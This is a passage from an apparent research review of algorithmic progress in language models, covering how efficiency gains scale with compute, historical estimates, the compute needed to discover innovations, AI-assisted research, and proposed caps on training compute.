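| LSTM to transformer | Grows about 2.4-fold per tenfold increase in compute | Up to about 10^17 FLOP | Direction fairly likely, rate uncertain |
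| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | Shrinks to 1 near 10^19 FLOP, then grows | Calculated from a fitted loss formula | Direction firm, size uncertain |
| Dense model to sparse mixture of experts | Grows by about a quarter per tenfold increase | Up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, with one larger check | Direction fairly firm, size disputed |
| Small changes to the 2017 transformer | Nearly constant, rising about 10 per cent per tenfold increase | Up to about 10^17 FLOP | Tested only as a group |
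| Growing a model during training | Grows by about 9 per cent per tenfold increase | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with one larger check | One study |
| SGD to AdamW | Roughly constant | Models of up to tens of millions of parameters | Weak |
| AdamW to Muon | Roughly constant at about 1.4 | Up to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP | Disputed, but the reported decline has a likely explanation |
| AdamW to ADANA | Grows with the length of training | Models of up to 253 million parameters | Weak |
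| Filtering web text | Shrinks, eventually below 1 | Small samples, models of up to 1 billion parameters | Direction firm when text is scarce, crossing point very uncertain |
| Better text corpora overall | Unknown | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP | Large gain at that scale, trend unmeasured |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably grows at first | Chess and text models, up to about 10^21 FLOP | No gain curve exists |

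Most of the gains that grow with scale come from removing a limit that tightens as runs get larger. An LSTM's memory grows more slowly than the model, the Kaplan rule trains large models on too little text, and a dense model uses every parameter for every token. Muon's gain doesn't depend on such a limit, since models trained with it learn more from each token by about the same factor at every size. Filtering helps small models more because the text it removes would waste capacity that a large model can spare. This explanation is an interpretation of past cases, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a new method will scale.

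The gains that grow with compute do so at very different rates. If compute rises a millionfold and the fitted slopes hold, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 200-fold, the gain from a sparse mixture of experts grows fourfold, and the gain from the small changes less than doubles. Any estimate of the field's total gain therefore depends mainly on the transformer, whose slope comes from some of the smallest experiments in the table.

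### Estimating yearly progress from past models

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from records of past models instead of experiments. Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training text and losses on standard test texts. They fitted the Chinchilla formula with one addition, that parameters and training tokens become more valuable every year:

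L = E + A / (N · e^(n·t))^α + B / (D · e^(d·t))^β

Here t is time in years, and n and d are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and text. Since compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the combined rate n + d. This compute halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold reduction each year that is usually rounded to three.

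The 22,000-fold total comes from extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023, at the slightly faster rate of the ten best-fitting versions of the formula. Later work often assigns it to 2012–2023, the period the data cover. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving as large as 10,000-fold between actual models. They also warned that their results are not good evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by adopting every modern innovation.

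In the formula, progress depends on the date, not on the size of the training run. But runs also grew every year, so a gain that grows with compute can look like a series of new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which the transformer's gain over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, and nobody invents anything in between. The statistics would still show a further tenfold improvement, or about 39 per cent a year.

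One commenter on the post doubted that the estimate makes this mistake, because the data include models of different sizes from different dates. If transformers had not improved since 2018, a later transformer would do no better than an earlier one with the same compute, and the fit should show no progress. This is right in principle, but compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that Ho and colleagues themselves say the two are hard to separate.

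Their estimate assumes that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, found to be 4.6 per cent, and leaves the exponents unchanged. This gives a gain of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP. The assumption makes a gain in the hundreds at 10^22 FLOP, which the LSTM experiment implies, almost impossible.

### Selection bias

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. If better methods lead developers to use less text, the fit overestimates progress. In simulations with a true rate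 of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the hidden quality of developers' methods and the amount of text had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5.

Whitfill's first guess is that the published rate is about nine times too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for training text at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. A lower exponent makes the yearly rate look higher. Because the rate is logarithmic, dividing it by nine would turn a threefold yearly saving into one of about 13 per cent.

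However, this comparison of exponents is weak evidence. The experiments subtract the irreducible loss before fitting the exponent, but the preferred model of Ho and colleagues sets that loss to zero. Setting it to zero lowers both the exponent for text and the coefficient for time, so their ratio, the rate of progress, can stay about the same. Ho and colleagues report that including irreducible loss made little difference to the halving time. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's note as finding that progress may be an order of magnitude smaller, but Whitfill leaves the direction of the bias open.

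Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, partly avoid the problem by estimating a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. They used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Between late 2022 to autumn 2023 and mid-2024 to early 2025, progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods. But two models from the same company could still differ greatly. After adjustment for date and compute, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so the developer's identity captures only part of the hidden quality.

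### Faster estimates and changing slopes

More recent estimates based on benchmarks are often higher. An Epoch AI article lists central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. In it, Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 estimate, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess covers data and later training stages as well as algorithms.

Some of the estimates come from fitting a trend line to models that reach the same score with less compute. With few models, these estimates can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one pair over a year implies that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

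Estimates of algorithmic progress in policy documents vary accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. Neither range is specific to one size of training run.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain what it would take to find out. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

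capability = k · ln F + b

Better algorithms raise b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over families of Llama models trained with the same recipe. With a yearly Δb of 0.297, the saving is about 6-fold a year. This result is very sensitive to k. Using k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a 4-fold saving, and using k from the Llama 3.1 models alone gives a 20-fold saving.

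Algorithms could also raise k, which would make the line steeper. The saving would then depend on the size of the run. If a new method raised k by 10 per cent, its gain would be 2.5 times as large at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^21. The study had too few models to test for this and assumed a constant k.

### Rebuilding the total from known innovations

Gundlach and colleagues worked in the other direction and asked how much of the 22,000-fold total they could explain with particular innovations. At their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they multiply three factors:

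352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (scale-invariant changes) ≈ 3,360

The last factor is roughly the 1.33-fold joint gain from the small changes multiplied by the assumed twofold gain from mixtures of experts. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

The figure of 352 is an adjusted extrapolation of the LSTM experiment. The fitted lines give a gain of about 1,400 for a 2017-style transformer that divides its compute well, which Gundlach and colleagues then adjust to represent a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule. This adjustment credits a factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule instead of the transformer, so the total gain barely depends on how harmful the Kaplan rule was. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that factor would fall to 2.4, but the transformer's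 share would rise to about 540 and the total would stay the same.

How the smaller innovations are counted matters more. The fitted lines imply that these changes give a gain of about 2.6 times at this budget, rather than 1.33, because the modern transformer's line is slightly steeper. Using that figure and keeping the twofold gain for mixtures of experts would roughly double the total. If the mixture-of-experts gain grew instead of staying at twofold, the total would rise further for designs developed after 2023.

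At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations improve compute efficiency by a factor of only about 20 if the LSTM has this much compute, or 36 if the new model has it. Anyone doing very small runs therefore could not benefit from most of the progress in the reconstruction.

The total of 3,360 comes from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, gave 6,930 and used a narrower range of LSTM sizes. Commentators often still quote the older figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, takes the part of the 6,930 that does not depend on scale, about 2.6, and spreads it over eleven years to get a rate of 9 per cent a year. That rate underestimates progress at fixed compute, because even a developer who never enlarges its training runs benefits from switching to the transformer.

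The revised total is about a sixth to a seventh of the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Better data, better tokenizers and many minor innovations could account for the rest, but so could an error in either number. The reconstruction shows that a few innovations and much more compute could produce a trend of about the observed size, but it cannot confirm the historical estimate because the total is so sensitive to the LSTM's slope.

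### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains grow with scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs and by 0 per cent when measured against dense transformers.

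The 63 per cent comes from the difference in slopes. Compute in the scenario grows a little over fourfold a year, and an LSTM falls further behind a transformer with every increase. The rounded exponents give a rate of about 60 to 70 per cent, depending on which transformer one uses. The 0 per cent depends on assuming that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain. When the comparison is with a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule, the rate changes over time, because the penalty for following the rule does not grow steadily with compute.

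Both rates are valid, but they are useful for different questions. A historian might want to know how much compute the methods of 2012 would need to match a current model. A developer deciding whether to train again next year with the same budget needs to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's. A large gain over LSTMs does not help with that, because the gain over an old algorithm can keep growing for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

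### Progress at fixed compute

Forethought recalculated the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025 with compute held constant, which removes the part of the measured progress that comes from larger runs. Along the compute frontier, where notable models reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by 2025, the total gain was 21,400-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, and efficiency doubled about every 13 months.

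The revised constants lower the frontier total but barely change the doubling times. The table below shows the gain of the 2017-style transformer over the LSTM, multiplied by 2.6 to account for the scale-invariant changes.

| Compute of the new model (FLOP) | Total gain over the LSTM | Average doubling time, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 36 | 19 months |
| 10^18 | about 160 | 13 months |
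| 10^20 | about 740 | 10 months |
| 10^22 | about 3,300 | 8 months |
| 2 × 10^23 | about 8,900 | 7 months |

There is thus no single rate of progress at fixed compute, and the averages don't show when the progress happened. At any fixed budget, nearly all of it comes from replacing the LSTM, a one-time change. The remaining factor of 2.6, spread over eight years, is about 13 per cent a year, or a doubling time of almost six years. For a developer at the frontier, the gain over the LSTM kept rising after the switch because its training runs kept getting larger.

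Forecasts often leave out this difference. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026) compare developers on a constant budget with developers whose spending grows exponentially, and assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for both. They prove that the gap between the two groups eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score. The proof still holds if small developers improve more slowly, provided that their effective compute keeps growing exponentially, but catching up would take longer.

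### Progress the reconstruction leaves out

The 13 per cent a year covers only the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues listed. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the experiments tested six innovations, while the field has produced over 40, including Muon, fine-grained experts and a compressed form of attention. A reply on behalf of the Gundlach team said that most of these came after the study's 2023 cut-off. That is a fair defence, but it also makes 13 per cent a poor estimate for more recent years. The post itself allows for up to another tenfold gain between 2018 and 2026 from improvements to the learning algorithm other than the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, or up to about 30 per cent a year.

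Training data are a larger omission. Gundlach and colleagues only cite a comparison of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most common datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other, although the best new one reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Better data probably explain little of the original 22,000, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed test texts, and that loss improves only slightly when the training text becomes more educational. Better data matter much more for estimates based on benchmarks.

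Several comparisons at modest scale show much faster progress once they include data:

- The post examines nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, the saving is about 100-fold, a doubling time of just under 13 months. The author's rough guess is that better data contributed 8-fold, learning algorithms 5-fold and more efficient use of the chips 2.5-fold.
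- Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used the same amount of training compute and scores far higher on MMLU. The improvement corresponds to a saving of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.
- Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a score of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 10^23 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

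None of these comparisons involves an LSTM, so the switch to the transformer can't explain their results. In the controlled experiment with seven corpora and seven recipes, the rate at 10^19 FLOP was slower, at 1.57-fold a year, but still well above 13 per cent. Progress at fixed compute has therefore been substantial since 2018, even though little of it came from architecture. The uncontrolled comparisons probably overstate this progress somewhat, because developers now choose data that resemble benchmark questions. The compute counts also leave out any larger model used for distillation.

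Recent progress at the frontier poses a similar difficulty. If most algorithmic progress came from larger runs, it should slow when compute stops growing. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that, on its common scale, frontier progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. But the method produces many false positives, and the change fell just short of the study's own threshold.

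Mertens and colleagues found instead that, up to March 2025, added compute alone could account for the whole improvement in the best MMLU-Pro score. The top model at the end of that period, GPT-4.5, used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start. But GPT-4.5 was exceptionally large and had no reasoning training, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models that followed. The reconstruction also leaves out those models' gains from reinforcement learning.

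Finally, past progress at fixed compute may not show what researchers could have achieved if they had focused on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were planning ever larger runs. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Researchers cannot test this against the historical record, because frontier compute grew throughout the period it covers.

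## How much compute it takes to discover an innovation

The compute at which an innovation becomes useful can be very different from the compute researchers need to find and confirm it. The Chinchilla rule, for example, is useful mainly in very large runs, but Porian and colleagues recovered it from small ones. A gain that is the same at every scale can still take a lot of compute to confirm. A 10 per cent saving in compute changes the loss of a small model by only about 0.02, so researchers may need many runs to tell it from noise. The compute needed for discovery matters because a developer who is short of compute has less of it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

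### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models from 2024. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained for the original paper and worked out the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). Some of the innovations lower the loss, while others spread training over many chips, use less precise arithmetic or let models handle longer texts.

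Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Eight of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. The test of one method for splitting a model across many chips used machines as fast as about 480 Nvidia H100s.

For the other 27, compute per paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed across the catalogue grew 2.14-fold a year, but speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. Frontier training runs grew faster still, roughly fourfold a year by the figure Gundlach and colleagues use, so the typical published experiment shrank relative to the largest models.

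Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted within various compute and hardware limits. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Hardware figures exist for only 23 of the innovations, and about half of those needed no more than eight H100s. Most of the papers above that limit describe ways to spread training over many chips, which a researcher with eight chips would hardly need.

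These shares are averages over a decade in which experiments became much larger. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute to discover than GPT-2 took to train, and seven of them took over 30 times as much. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that requires non-negligible compute will take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That would be about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

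Barnett's catalogue leaves out the compute used for failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, and later studies that confirmed a method at larger scale. It also omits secret research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and innovations in reinforcement learning and other post-training. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it, and could often have used smaller models or stopped unpromising runs sooner. The figures are therefore a lower limit on the compute researchers used, though the discoveries might have needed less.

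### Cost against size of gain

Barnett gives every innovation equal weight and leaves comparing each innovation's gain with the compute needed to discover it to future work. The gains reported in earlier sections allow a rough comparison for a few innovations.

| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | About 340 over the LSTM at 10^22 FLOP, by extrapolation |
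| Rotary positions | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44 in very small runs |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.09 over LayerNorm in very small runs |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17 in very small runs |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.05 × 10^23 | Probably 2 to 6 for the largest models of the time |
| Fine-grained experts (DeepSeekMoE) | 1.2 × 10^23 | Around 7 over a dense model at 10^22 FLOP, partly due to older designs |

Of the six innovations, the one with by far the largest gain took the least compute to discover. Its inventors trained all their models, including the variants they tested for comparison, on one machine with eight P100 chips. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could repeat the work in little more than a day.

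The Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer paper, for a much smaller gain. Barnett's figure must also exclude the Chinchilla model itself, which took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding that confirming run brings the total to nearly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17,000 times the transformer paper's compute.

This contrast is partly due to the papers' different aims. The transformer paper mainly tested translation, and researchers learned how well the design scaled only by training larger models over the following years. The Chinchilla study set out to measure a scaling rule and confirm it at full size in a single project. The comparison still shows that a compute limit on experiments could block half the innovations in the catalogue without blocking the most valuable one.

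### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Josephson draws the opposite lesson from history and guesses that changes which work best at large scale account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain so far. Josephson may be right about the scale at which the gains appear, but that doesn't show that researchers needed large training runs to discover those changes.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected on these grounds. Greenblatt estimates that the final experiments behind the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention each took around 10^19 FLOP, and that their inventors probably noticed the benefit in runs 5 to 100 times smaller. Greenblatt concedes that these three are not typical, because a very large improvement is easier to spot, so it is likely to be found early, in small experiments.

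Testing at one small size can mislead. HybridNorm, text filtering and some optimizers looked better in smaller models than in larger ones, and the Kaplan rule came from distorted small runs. Promising changes can also look bad at first, as longer attempts did in reinforcement learning, and a researcher who stopped early would have rejected them.

Developers describe the same problem. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that changes that help at small scale can hurt at large scale, and that researchers never know for certain whether a trend will hold. He gave this as one reason to keep training large models. In another interview, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Douglas said that developers want to be sure of the algorithm before they pay for a large run. Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic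 that runs experiments to reduce this uncertainty, stresses in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that researchers need to know what they can't learn from an experiment.

Researchers can learn much more by testing a change at several sizes and fitting a line. Using small runs, Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer, and Chen and colleagues closely predicted the loss of a larger run. A fitted line is more reliable for telling whether a gain is growing than for predicting how large it will become. In the invented example from the first section, a tiny error in one exponent changed the gain in a large run by a factor of about 2.5 either way, but would not have changed a developer's decision about whether to adopt the method.

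Small runs also use little enough compute that developers can repeat them for many ideas. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP and tests ideas in three stages.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Compute per idea (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000 | 10^20 | 10^23 |
| Comparison | 50 | 10^22 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Confirmation | 3 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |

The whole programme uses 3.6 per cent as much compute as the final run, and confirming three ideas takes more than four fifths of that. The risk is that screening would discard any idea that only helps above 10^20 FLOP. Running every idea at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP as well would add 11 per cent to the compute used for screening and reveal many of the ideas whose benefit grows with scale. It would not reveal trends that change at larger scales, or most of the breakdowns that occur only in large models.

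In practice, developers face tighter limits, because experiments also take time and chips that they could use for other work. According to Epoch AI, this is part of the reason OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Applying OpenAI's new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long or required too much compute for experiments.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

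With less compute, researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop them earlier and reason more about which ideas deserve a test. How far this can go depends on how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often describe this with a production function, here for research effort F from research compute K and labour L:

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The constant γ sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for fixed compute. They are complements when σ is below 1, and fixed compute then limits F. In that case, as L grows without limit, L^ρ goes to zero and F approaches γ^(1/ρ) · K.

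If compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, the ceilings are as follows.

| Elasticity σ | Highest possible research effort with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present level |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

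They then assumed that research depends on how many experiments a firm can run near the size of the largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

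Neither estimate is strong evidence. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so research compute cancels out of the second equation, and the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with wages, chip prices and training compute. The higher estimate dropped to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

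The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Tom Davidson argues that they mostly are in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. Davidson reasons that if researchers had depended on those experiments, algorithmic progress would have slowed, but progress did not slow.

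Josephson replies that what counts as a "small" experiment has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with a frontier run, but it is far more than independent researchers can afford, and it may be large enough to reveal gains that depend on scale. Measured progress could also have stayed fast while researchers discovered new methods more slowly, if larger runs kept making old methods such as the transformer more valuable.

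Davidson also points out that when a method doubles efficiency, researchers can use the same compute to run twice as many experiments that reach a given level of capability. This holds fully only if the gain is the same at every scale. The innovations since 2017 did make small experiments more productive, but by the fitted lines in the previous section, they raised efficiency more than 50 times as much for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP as for one of 10^18 FLOP.

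Davidson also questions the use of economic estimates from other industries. Studies of manufacturing and similar industries usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson considers a ceiling on research speed below 10 times the present level implausible and puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour with fixed compute would speed research up about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1.

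Greenblatt guesses that progress would be about half as fast with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute. This assumes research speed is proportional to roughly the square root of compute, and 5^0.5 is about 2.2. If AI systems did all the research, Greenblatt guesses that the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the developer could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. Both guesses concern modest changes from present conditions, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold cut.

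### DeepSeek under chip restrictions

DeepSeek is the usual example of researchers making up for scarce compute. American export controls limited the Chinese company's access to the best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s. Josephson credits the lower compute use to a mixture-of-experts design, a compressed form of attention and less precise arithmetic.

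The elevenfold difference doesn't measure the gain from DeepSeek's research, because the two models had different training data and designs. The figure also covers only the final run, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's research took little compute. Barnett traces five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek itself, and the published experiments behind those five alone used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a sixth of the compute for the final run, which processed 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

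The other 12 innovations came from elsewhere. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: improve algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. DeepSeek made some improvements of its own and copied many others from published research, so it didn't have to make those discoveries itself.

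Barnett thinks that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for most of the experiments in the catalogue. Josephson expects the controls to slow the discovery and confirmation of the most valuable methods, but not to stop smaller improvements. DeepSeek's record fits both views, since the company had far fewer chips than its American rivals but still enough for experiments well above GPT-2 scale.

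### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of the research, which increases labour much faster than hiring could. The most detailed look at this effect inside a leading developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

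This looks like evidence that labour can replace compute, but training compute is only part of what Anthropic uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 · (research compute)^0.45

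If AI doubles effective labour while research compute stays fixed, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent attributes about 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. AI systems might also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing better ones. According to Air Street Press, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models picked the better next step in research about 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent the previous November.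 Moskovitz still rated their judgement below that of an average researcher, perhaps by Anthropic's standard.

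## Whether a cap on training compute would slow algorithmic progress

If a law capped training compute, gains that grow with scale would stop growing. Whether researchers would also find new methods more slowly depends on whether the law limits single training runs, a developer's total compute, or chips.

### Three kinds of cap

A per-run cap limits the compute of any single training run. Developers can't use gains that appear only in larger runs, but they can still run as many smaller experiments as they can afford. For example, a company with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. It could train about 1,250 models of that size in a year and use nearly all of them to test ideas.

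A research-compute cap limits all the compute a developer uses in a given period, including experiments. It mainly affects the discovery of new methods. A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP a year could still use almost all of it on one large run, but that would leave very little for testing methods first.

A hardware cap limits the computing power of the chips that someone may own or use. It blocks both the discovery and the use of large-scale gains, because developers use the same chips for experiments and final training runs. It also limits how many AI systems can do research at once, since they run on chips too. But it does not set a fixed maximum on the compute used in a training run, because a developer can train for longer. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in five years.

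Governments could cap the stock of chips or the flow of new ones. *Plan A*, a post that suggests further work on the AI 2040 scenario described below, mentions both as forms of arms control for chips. A limit on the flow still lets the stock grow, so it delays large training runs rather than preventing them.

### Two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit the compute used in each training run. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

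The draft also limits everyone outside monitored facilities to 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, so a determined group could still exceed the monitoring threshold in secret, but a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take years. Both limits are measured in computation, so faster chips would make a capped run cheaper but not larger.

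The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist. A researcher could therefore be allowed to use 10^23 FLOP but not to test a new architecture with it. This rule would hinder discovery much more than the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

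That cap is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP in training, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly a thousand times the cap. They chose a conservative figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce dangerous capabilities, and they expect negotiators might change it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise calls the draft an example of such an agreement.

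*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, takes nearly the opposite approach, holding back algorithms while training runs continue to grow. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Tillman's account for Forethought, training runs grow a millionfold, from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 FLOP in 2035.

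According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, two of the plan's principles are to prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research and to publish the architectures and training methods that developers use in frontier training data centres. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that companies could still research new algorithms but would have to make them public. The countries in the deal would then decide which were too dangerous to use.

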